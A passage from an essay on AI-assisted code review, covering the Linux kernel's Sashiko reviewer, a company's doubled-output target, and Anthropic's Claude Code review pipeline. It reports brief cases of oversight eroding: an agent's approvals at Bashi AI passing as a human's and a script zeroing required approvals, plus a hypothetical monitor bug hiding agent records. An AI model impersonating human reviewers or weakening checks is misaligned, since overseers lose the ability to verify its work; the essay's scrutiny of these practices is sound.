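The Linux kernel has similar rules for authors. Its *coding assistants* page requires the person submitting code to review everything the AI wrote, and forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies their right to submit the code. The guidelines on *generated content* add that submitters must understand the whole submission and be ready to respond to comments. But in July 2026, developers were debating whether to stop requiring people to disclose AI use. One thought that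 Sashiko could probably identify AI-written changes more reliably than their authors would label them.

### What Sashiko caught

Linux kernel developers send changes, called patches, to mailing lists, and the maintainers of each part of the kernel decide what to accept. In March, Roman Gushchin of Google announced an AI reviewer called Sashiko in *Introduce Sashiko* (Gushchin, 2026). Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns Sashiko's code. At launch, Sashiko used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model.

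The tool's documentation, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, describes 11 stages. In the first seven, the model checks different aspects of a patch, such as whether the code matches its description, whether it releases memory correctly and whether an attacker could exploit it. In the last four, the model merges duplicate concerns, drops those that the code contradicts, estimates how serious the rest are and writes a reply.

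To test Sashiko, the developers took the latest 1,000 kernel changes marked as fixing a bug from an earlier change. Sashiko found 53.6% of those bugs. The test included only bugs that human reviewers had missed. The documentation describes the result as already better than people in some sense for that reason, but the test can't show whether Sashiko finds more bugs than people do overall, because it left out the bugs that people caught.

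The result is still useful because it directly measures how many of the bugs that people missed the tool catches, whereas the model in the first section relied on the assumption that the tool and the person miss faults independently. If kernel reviewers keep working as they do now, Sashiko could warn them about roughly half of the bugs they miss, at least among those that are later found and fixed. The test doesn't show how many of the bugs that people now catch Sashiko would also catch, which a maintainer would need to know before deciding to read less carefully.

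The documentation also warns that Sashiko may find different bugs when it reviews the same patch twice, so a clean result could partly be luck.

### How many of its warnings are false

Estimates of Sashiko's false alarm rate vary widely. Its documentation puts the rate "well within 20% range", based on a limited number of manual checks, and says that most of the false alarms are debatable. In a May 2026 discussion he started, *Stop false review statements* (Kozlowski, 2026), Krzysztof Kozlowski estimated that 80% to 90% of Sashiko's findings were false. Guenter Roeck, who maintains the kernel's hardware-monitoring code, replied that 80% to 90% of those he had seen were true.

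Part of the disagreement may come from people counting different things. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, describes an earlier argument about this. Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory-management code, had cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer, pointed out that this was the share of reviews, not individual comments.

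Suppose Sashiko writes 100 reviews with five comments each, and 60 of the reviews identify exactly one real bug. Then 60% of the reviews find a bug, but only 12% of the comments (60 of 500) are right. Morton's and Kozlowski's figures could therefore both be accurate. Roeck's is harder to reconcile with Kozlowski's, although Sashiko may do better on some parts of the kernel than on others, and both figures were rough estimates from experience. Gushchin wrote that Sashiko "desperately" needed better benchmarks for false positives, in a passage quoted in a reply to the announcement.

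If 85% of comments are false, a volunteer has to dismiss nearly six false comments for each real bug. At ten minutes each, that takes almost an hour, compared with about two minutes if 15% are false. It may be worth spending an hour to prevent a serious kernel bug. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, another maintainer, wrote that accuracy of only 20% to 30% would be worthwhile if Sashiko were good at finding security problems. But he also complained that it had sent nine replies to his series of 13 patches, and asked for one short email instead. Kozlowski had stopped reading its reviews, so they could no longer alert him to real bugs. Maintainers had also learned to skip comments from earlier bots, which caused the same problem.

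### Who can sign as a reviewer

The May argument began because Sashiko had started adding a "Reviewed-by" line to patches in which it found nothing wrong. Gushchin wanted to save maintainers from looking up the result on a website. However, kernel reviewers use this line to state that they consider the patch appropriate and know of no serious remaining problems. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who works on the kernel's tools, objected that the line also gives the reviewer responsibility, since developers' software uses it to contact the reviewer about later problems.

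Roeck asked where the rules excluded AI and said he now trusted Sashiko's feedback significantly more than human reviews. Jonathan Corbet, who had written the rule, replied that he had people in mind and that automated reviewers "weren't really on the radar". Gushchin paused the practice. Within days, Kozlowski (2026) proposed in *Clarify that "reviewer" is a person* that a reviewer must be "a person with known identity", and Corbet accepted the change on 25 May.

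This is stricter than GitHub's current rule, which lets projects count Copilot's approval toward the required number of approvals. The difference matters most in parts of the kernel that require a second person. Jani Nikula, a graphics developer at Intel, said that some graphics code needs at least two people involved, and he expected that to stay true even if the kernel found a way to record AI reviews.

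The rule doesn't ensure that anyone reads a patch carefully. Not every part of the kernel requires a "Reviewed-by" line, and a maintainer who trusts Sashiko can still skim a patch and accept it. One message in the discussion also pointed out that a clean result from an AI is hard to judge. Sashiko had approved a one-line patch that the maintainer then considered not good enough.

Developers have also disagreed about whether patch authors must answer Sashiko. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Morton proposed requiring answers for memory-management patches and that Stoakes and others objected. One developer thought Sashiko was not yet ready for that part of the kernel and asked for a way to mark which parts of a review were useful. The developers of ext4, a file system, decided to welcome Sashiko. Theodore Ts'o compared it to an Intel testing bot that people had accepted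 because its reports were useful and it raised few false alarms. According to Gushchin, as of May, Sashiko sent emails only for parts of the kernel whose maintainers had asked for them.

### Help for newcomers or one less teacher

Supporters of AI review hope it will deal with routine faults and leave maintainers more time for design and other matters of judgement. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 18 of the 200 people who described changes to their habits had started using AI to help with reviewing, some of them for this reason. This doesn't show whether they saved any time.

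AI review could also help newcomers directly. A lack of response from maintainers is one reason people abandon pull requests, so a fast automated reply may be better than none. Authors can also run Sashiko on their own computers before they send a patch, to fix mistakes in private. They must then sort true warnings from false ones themselves, which is fairer to maintainers but hard on beginners. A newcomer could spend an evening fixing correct code because of a false alarm that an experienced developer might recognise in seconds.

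The opposing argument is that maintainers learn their job by reviewing and being reviewed. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, wrote that junior reviewers miss things at first but their reviews become more valuable with time, which is why he tolerates the early noise. A bot produces far more noise and doesn't learn from the maintainer's replies. Pinchart also opposed forcing authors to act on automated reviews. If Sashiko finds the simple bugs before anyone else looks, beginners may have fewer chances to find something useful.

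That is plausible, but none of these sources measures it. The best evidence that reviewers are teaching less concerns AI-written code. In the survey, 54 of 195 people with usable answers said their comments on AI-written changes had become blunter or less like mentoring. They were reacting to code whose author might not learn from an explanation, so they might still teach a newcomer whose own code an AI had reviewed.

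Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, found that open-source projects tended to have more active contributors after people began using AI chat tools to write code. Work was spread more evenly among them, but a few people still accounted for most of the discussion. This suggests that contributing can become easier even when joining the discussion does not. However, projects in the full dataset averaged only about two contributors, so it provides little evidence about large projects where many contributions from strangers await review.

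Rules against poor AI contributions can also keep out newcomers. During a January 2026 debate about the kernel's guidelines, Dan Williams suggested that people should show they can review a change of similar complexity before they expect others to engage with theirs. Levin replied that only 177 of the 1,902 people with a single change had ever signed a review, so the rule would have shut out more than 1,700 of them. LLVM requires contributors to understand and explain their own changes, which is easier for beginners and a more relevant test.

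The kernel's reliance on Google is another risk. Corbet (2026), in *Development tools*, expects Google to eventually stop donating the computing power for Sashiko, and hopes that developers will still be able to do their own reviews by then. Another company could pay for the computing power, but a project can't quickly replace reviewers who never learned to find bugs themselves.

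## Paid teams: one company's output target and the frontier labs

Employees can't reject changes as freely as volunteer maintainers can, because the changes come from colleagues whose work the company wants to release. A company can also tell its staff to produce more, which gives reviewers more to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a software company where developers roughly doubled their output after the company set a target for it. AI reviewers took on much of the extra reviewing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes further with one of its own products by letting some changes merge without a person's approval.

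### An order to double output

In June 2025, the software company's chief technology officer emailed its engineers a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, with the help of AI. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. Hao He and colleagues, none of whom worked there, analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and followed 802 developers.

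The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared developers who started using AI with colleagues whose AI use didn't change that month, and linked AI use to a roughly 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at once in early 2026, so they couldn't tell what caused it. The median size of a change also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

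The target counted merged pull requests but not reviews. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

### More human reviews, covering less of the code

The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half.

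These percentages don't show how much the total grew. The table below applies them to an imaginary team whose output starts at 100 pull requests a month and grows as fast as the company's did.

| Pull requests per month | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All | 100 | 310 |

People on this team comment on two-thirds more pull requests than before. That fits the study's finding that the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout. Individual reviewers don't seem to have cut back on commenting when the AI reviewers arrived, but they approved many more changes without commenting and left the rest to the AI.

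The outcome is worse for the code, though, because each change became much less likely to get a comment from a person, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

The AI reviewers may not have caused this. If 1.5 times as many people had kept reviewing at their old pace, they would have covered only about 43% of the new pull requests, so human coverage would have dropped even without AI reviewers. The researchers couldn't separate the two causes because the company introduced AI review for everyone at about the same time. They found that AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month, so people weren't avoiding AI-written code in particular.

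In a regression that compares developers with their own past, the average number of human comments per pull request rose after the target was announced, enough to take a developer from one comment per pull request to about 1.8. Yet fewer pull requests had a review with a comment. Reviewers may have concentrated on fewer changes and written more about each. The count may also include authors' replies and instructions to agents.

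### Queues and automatic approval

AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, after adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change. They also had about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of review. The researchers attribute the delay to a backlog, because AI speeds up writing code but people have no more time to review it. Developers may also have given AI tasks that were more complicated in ways that the size of the change doesn't reflect.

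Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge at the peak in 2025. That figure improved in 2026, but reviewers may not have fully caught up. Among pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours before the increase in volume, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026.

The overall time fell because fewer changes waited for that kind of review. Towards the end of the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The researchers advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer review.

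### What reverts fail to measure

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests by the end of the study. This is reasonable evidence that the code didn't suddenly get much worse, but weak evidence about any slower or less visible decline in quality.

A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change instead of repairing it. A calendar bug that treats 2100 as a leap year could go unnoticed for a long time, and whoever found it would probably just correct the line. Reverts also don't measure whether the code has become harder to maintain or whether anyone still understands it.

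Growth in output also lowers the figure. Suppose a company always reverts 2% of its pull requests one month after merging them, and merges 10% more pull requests each month. Each month's reverts come from the previous month's smaller output, so they equal only about 1.8% of the current month's pull requests, even though the code hasn't improved.

The study also reports that AI-written pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes. People can often create a revert by pressing a button on GitHub. The figure measures who writes reverts, not how often AI-written code is reverted.

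### What other companies say they do

Few companies let researchers examine their records this closely, so most evidence about the others comes from surveys. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently.

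CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer separate from the agent that writes the code, sponsored the survey. It could gain customers if teams are short of human reviewers or worry about agents checking their own work. The answers may still be accurate, but they are people's impressions of their own workplaces.

Human review still seems common. In the same survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. A company can require this and also have agents review their own work. But 58% said they understood the code's intent without understanding every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Many of these manual reviews would therefore miss a fault in the details.

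Companies could respond by reserving human review for risky changes. CodeRabbit does this itself, and its chief executive told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes ship without a human review. Its engineers lose the freedom to skip review if they release risky changes without asking for one, until their record improves. However, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 22% said their organisations track faults that reach production. A company that doesn't track these faults will find it hard to tell whether it has cut human review too far.

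Respondents also disagreed about who is responsible. If one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it, 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable and 14% the person who approved it.

### How Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews a change

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes the same bottleneck as at the software company. Checking, reviewing and securing code now slow the team down, while writing it rarely does.

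Anthropic's engineers could not read every code change. Wang and two colleagues (2026) report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that changes to the company's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes per change, reading them all would take about 625 people working full-time. The Claude Code team has a separate repository but faces similar pressure there.

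The team's goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. It tracks progress by measuring human approvals, human comments and the time each change spends waiting for a person. The team is therefore trying to reduce human comments, which most studies of code review treat as a sign of oversight.

A typical change goes through these steps:

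1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent then reviews the change in a fresh session, without the conversation in which the first agent wrote it.
2. Automated checks run on the pull request, and any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the tool ranks those that survive by severity.
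4. A separate review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.
5. A classifier, which is a program that sorts changes by risk, decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one person or two.
6. The checks run again on the latest version of the code with the change added.
7. Anthropic's staff use the new version first. The team then releases it gradually and can switch off or undo a change that causes trouble.

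From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The team probably still reverted more pull requests in total. If output had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by 20%. The announcement covers only four months, during which the models and tools may have improved and the kinds of change may have shifted.

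### Which changes need a person

Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a software developer's response to Wang's post, lists billing, the auto-updater and the files that control the automated checks among them (paddo, 2026). An agent's approval never counts as a person's. At Bashi AI, an agent's approvals had passed as a person's because the agent submitted them from an engineer's account.

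These are sensible places for human attention. A mistake in the auto-updater could quickly reach users' computers and also stop them from receiving a fix. Someone who can change the automated checks can weaken every later review, much as the script at Bashi AI did when it set the required approvals to zero. Anthropic says its general approach to securing software is to place humans at "the highest leveraged points".

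For everything else, a risky change that the classifier wrongly rates as safe can merge without a person looking at it. The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. In one example from Anthropic, a one-line change that looked routine would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The AI reviewer caught it, and the engineer later said they would have missed it.

A required approval doesn't show how closely the reviewer looked at the code. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports from a conversation with Anthropic's Cat Wu that the human reviewer usually skims for obvious problems and breaches of the team's design principles, assuming that other checks have covered whether the code works correctly.

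While human review at the company with the output target declined as the workload grew, Anthropic has chosen to replace much of its human review with automated review. In terms of the first section's model, its team accepts a low human catch rate for ordinary bugs and relies on the tool's catch rate to compensate. A human approval therefore offers little protection against a functional bug that all the agents miss.

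According to paddo, the team tests its AI reviewer by turning every past incident into a test case, and it rejects any change to the reviewer that doesn't improve its score. These tests are better evidence than a count of comments, because they measure whether the reviewer finds known faults. Like the test of Sashiko on the Linux kernel, though, they include only faults that someone eventually discovered.

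### Tests that stand in for reading

The Claude Code team wants Claude to show evidence that a change works so that people don't have to figure that out from the code. Osmani (2026) says in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that an engineer can run dozens or hundreds of agents with such evidence, but can supervise only one or two at a time without it, because the engineer then has to check everything.

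Osmani recommends three kinds of test. An end-to-end test uses the whole program as a customer would, for example by adding an event to the calendar and checking that it appears on the right day. A property test checks that a rule holds for thousands of generated inputs. A differential test gives the old and new versions of a program the same inputs and compares the results.

A property test for the leap-year function could check that every 400-year period contains 97 leap years. The faulty version, which accepts every year divisible by four, would give 100 and fail, so a reviewer could see that something was wrong without reading the function.

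But somebody has to know that 97 is the right number. If an agent treats every fourth year as a leap year, it may write a test with 100 as the expected answer, and the faulty function will pass. Similarly, a differential test can't reveal a fault that was already in the old program. People who review less code may still catch these errors if they check what the tests assume, but not if they only skim the change for design problems.

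### Fifty rounds in one night

Fatigue doesn't limit how long an AI reviewer and a coding agent can keep responding to each other. One of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

Such a loop can continue even if most of the comments are correct. Each fix adds new code, which may contain a new fault or give the reviewer something else to question. In a payment project, paddo saw the reviewer find more bugs in the handling of refunds every round, some of which may have come from the previous round's fixes. A person would probably have suspected by the tenth round that the design was wrong.

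Reviewing old code also creates extra work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Anthropic had earlier presented finding an old bug as a benefit, when its reviewer caught one that kept wiping stored encryption keys in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. Finding such a bug is useful, but a pull request that also has to repair the surrounding code takes longer to finish and is harder for a person to follow.

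People may not see much of the exchange. In *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), an agent commonly handles the work that follows a review. It may fix a problem before the pull request's author returns. This saves the author interruptions, but it also removes an occasion when they would have had to understand the criticism.

### From 16% to 54% of pull requests with substantive comments

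Anthropic began selling its AI reviewer in March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says the company ran the tool on nearly every pull request. The share of pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% before it did so to 54% afterwards.

This is a large increase in review, but the announcement doesn't separate the tool's comments from people's. If people still commented on 16% of pull requests, and the tool commented on 45% regardless of whether a person had, together they would cover about 54%. The published figure would be the same if people had stopped commenting entirely and the tool had commented on 54%, so it doesn't show whether the tool added to human review or replaced it.

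Only about one pull request in six had previously been getting substantive comments, which weakens the idea that AI displaced a thorough human process. Anthropic said its engineers' code output had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Its customers described the same problem, with many of their pull requests getting "skims rather than deep reads".

Anthropic also reported that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This figure isn't comparable with the much higher estimates for Sashiko, because an engineer who ignores a wrong comment, or lets an agent act on it, may never mark it as wrong. The tool was also slower and more expensive than most AI reviewers, at about 20 minutes and $15 to $25 per review, and voting among agents may well have removed many false alarms.

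At launch, Anthropic said the tool would not approve pull requests and that approval was "still a human call". By October, the Claude Code team's lowest-risk changes needed no human approval. The product has since changed too. In November, the blog post *Claudeが「レビューする」だけじゃ終わらないところに、少しひっかかった* (claudenewsjp, 2026) cited a Digital Trends report on Claude Approvals, a feature that can automatically approve routine changes under rules a team sets.

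### Who understands the code

Wang's post describes two purposes of code review, finding problems and spreading knowledge of the code, but deals mainly with the first. On the second, InfoQ reports the claim that nobody on the team understands how all the parts of the code fit together. InfoQ's headline makes the stronger claim that nobody needs to.

In most large programs, nobody understood everything even when people wrote all the code. One engineer might know the billing system and another the updater, and together they could handle most problems. A team can manage without anyone understanding the whole program as long as somebody understands each part.

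Anthropic's goal makes that harder to achieve. If a pull request needs only one person and that person can be the author, nobody else has to learn anything from it. If Claude wrote the code and the author skimmed it, perhaps nobody has learned much. Dorner and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer could maintain the change without its author, and such a review would fail that test.

Claude can reread the code and explain it at any time, whereas a human author may have left the company. But a new session has to infer the reasons for a decision from whatever the team wrote down, and its explanation may be convincing but wrong, so someone still has to know enough to notice. If nobody does, the problem would be most serious during an incident that Claude couldn't fix or had made worse.

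According to InfoQ's summary, the team says there is a control it does not yet have, but the summary doesn't specify which one.

### Steering at Google DeepMind and optional review at OpenAI

A figure from Google DeepMind seems to show much more human involvement. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the lab reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The figure comes from an account of how far AI was speeding up the lab's own research, and it measures how much of the work AI can do alone.

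Steering means guiding an agent while it works, and review means examining the result. A person can do either without the other. An engineer might steer an agent by telling it to handle century years correctly, then see the tests pass and merge the change without reading it. An engineer might also review every line of a library update that an agent made overnight without any help.

The 88% figure therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many changes people reviewed. It also doesn't show how many changes were read by anyone other than the person who instructed the agent.

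OpenAI's 2026 post *Harness engineering* describes an even greater reliance on agents in one project, an internal product for which its Codex agent wrote all the code. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to, and the team had handed almost all of the reviewing to agents. This was an experiment by a small team, so it doesn't show how OpenAI reviews the code it uses to train its models.

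These figures can't be used to rank the labs by how much human review they do, because each lab published different information. Anthropic gave the share of its code that Claude writes and a goal for human approvals, Google DeepMind gave the share of changes that needed human help, and OpenAI described the rules of a single project. A useful comparison would need each lab's share of merged changes that someone other than the requester read before the merge, broken down by what the code does.

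### What is different about a frontier lab

Most companies buy their AI reviewer from a vendor and can switch to another. A lab has a commercial reason to use its own model for both writing and reviewing, and it sells the tools whose success it reports. Every reviewer Wang describes is Claude, which paddo considers the main gap in the process, since models from one family may share blind spots.

paddo's own logs contain 51 reviews in which a model from another company examined a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. Many of them covered the same code. A single large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29, and all the serious bugs came from about ten changes. The post doesn't compare these results with a second review by Claude, so some of the bugs might have turned up with any extra review. The result is still a good reason for Anthropic to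 try a different model on a sample of its changes and publish what it finds.

The code's purpose can matter even more. If a shopping site has a fault, the company can restore the previous version and refund some customers. Labs also write code to train new models and to monitor them. A fault in training code may affect a model's behaviour, and restoring the old code wouldn't change a model the lab had already trained. That model might later write and review code.

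Relying on reverts and incidents is a poor way to catch bugs in monitoring code. Suppose a change introduces a bug that makes a monitor skip very long records of an agent's work. The monitor raises fewer alarms, so the lab records fewer incidents, and the change looks like a success. The lab would find such a bug only by testing the monitor on records that should raise an alarm or by having someone read the code carefully.

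Claude Code is a product for programmers, and its team's rules don't necessarily apply to Anthropic's training or monitoring code, where the company may well require more human review. But a coding agent's own code still deserves some caution. Anthropic's engineers use the agent to write other software, so a fault in it could affect work far beyond the product.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence from paid teams. Anyone can count the reviews in a public GitHub project, as Duma and colleagues did, and debate what the counts mean. The company with the output target let independent researchers analyse its records and publish unfavourable results. Anthropic has published percentages about the Claude Code team but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't see how many changes merged without human review or whether the classifier chose the right changes for this.

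Some labs give outside evaluators access to internal information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. An evaluator with similar access could study code review by having experienced engineers closely read a random sample of the changes merged without human approval, then publishing how many serious faults they found.
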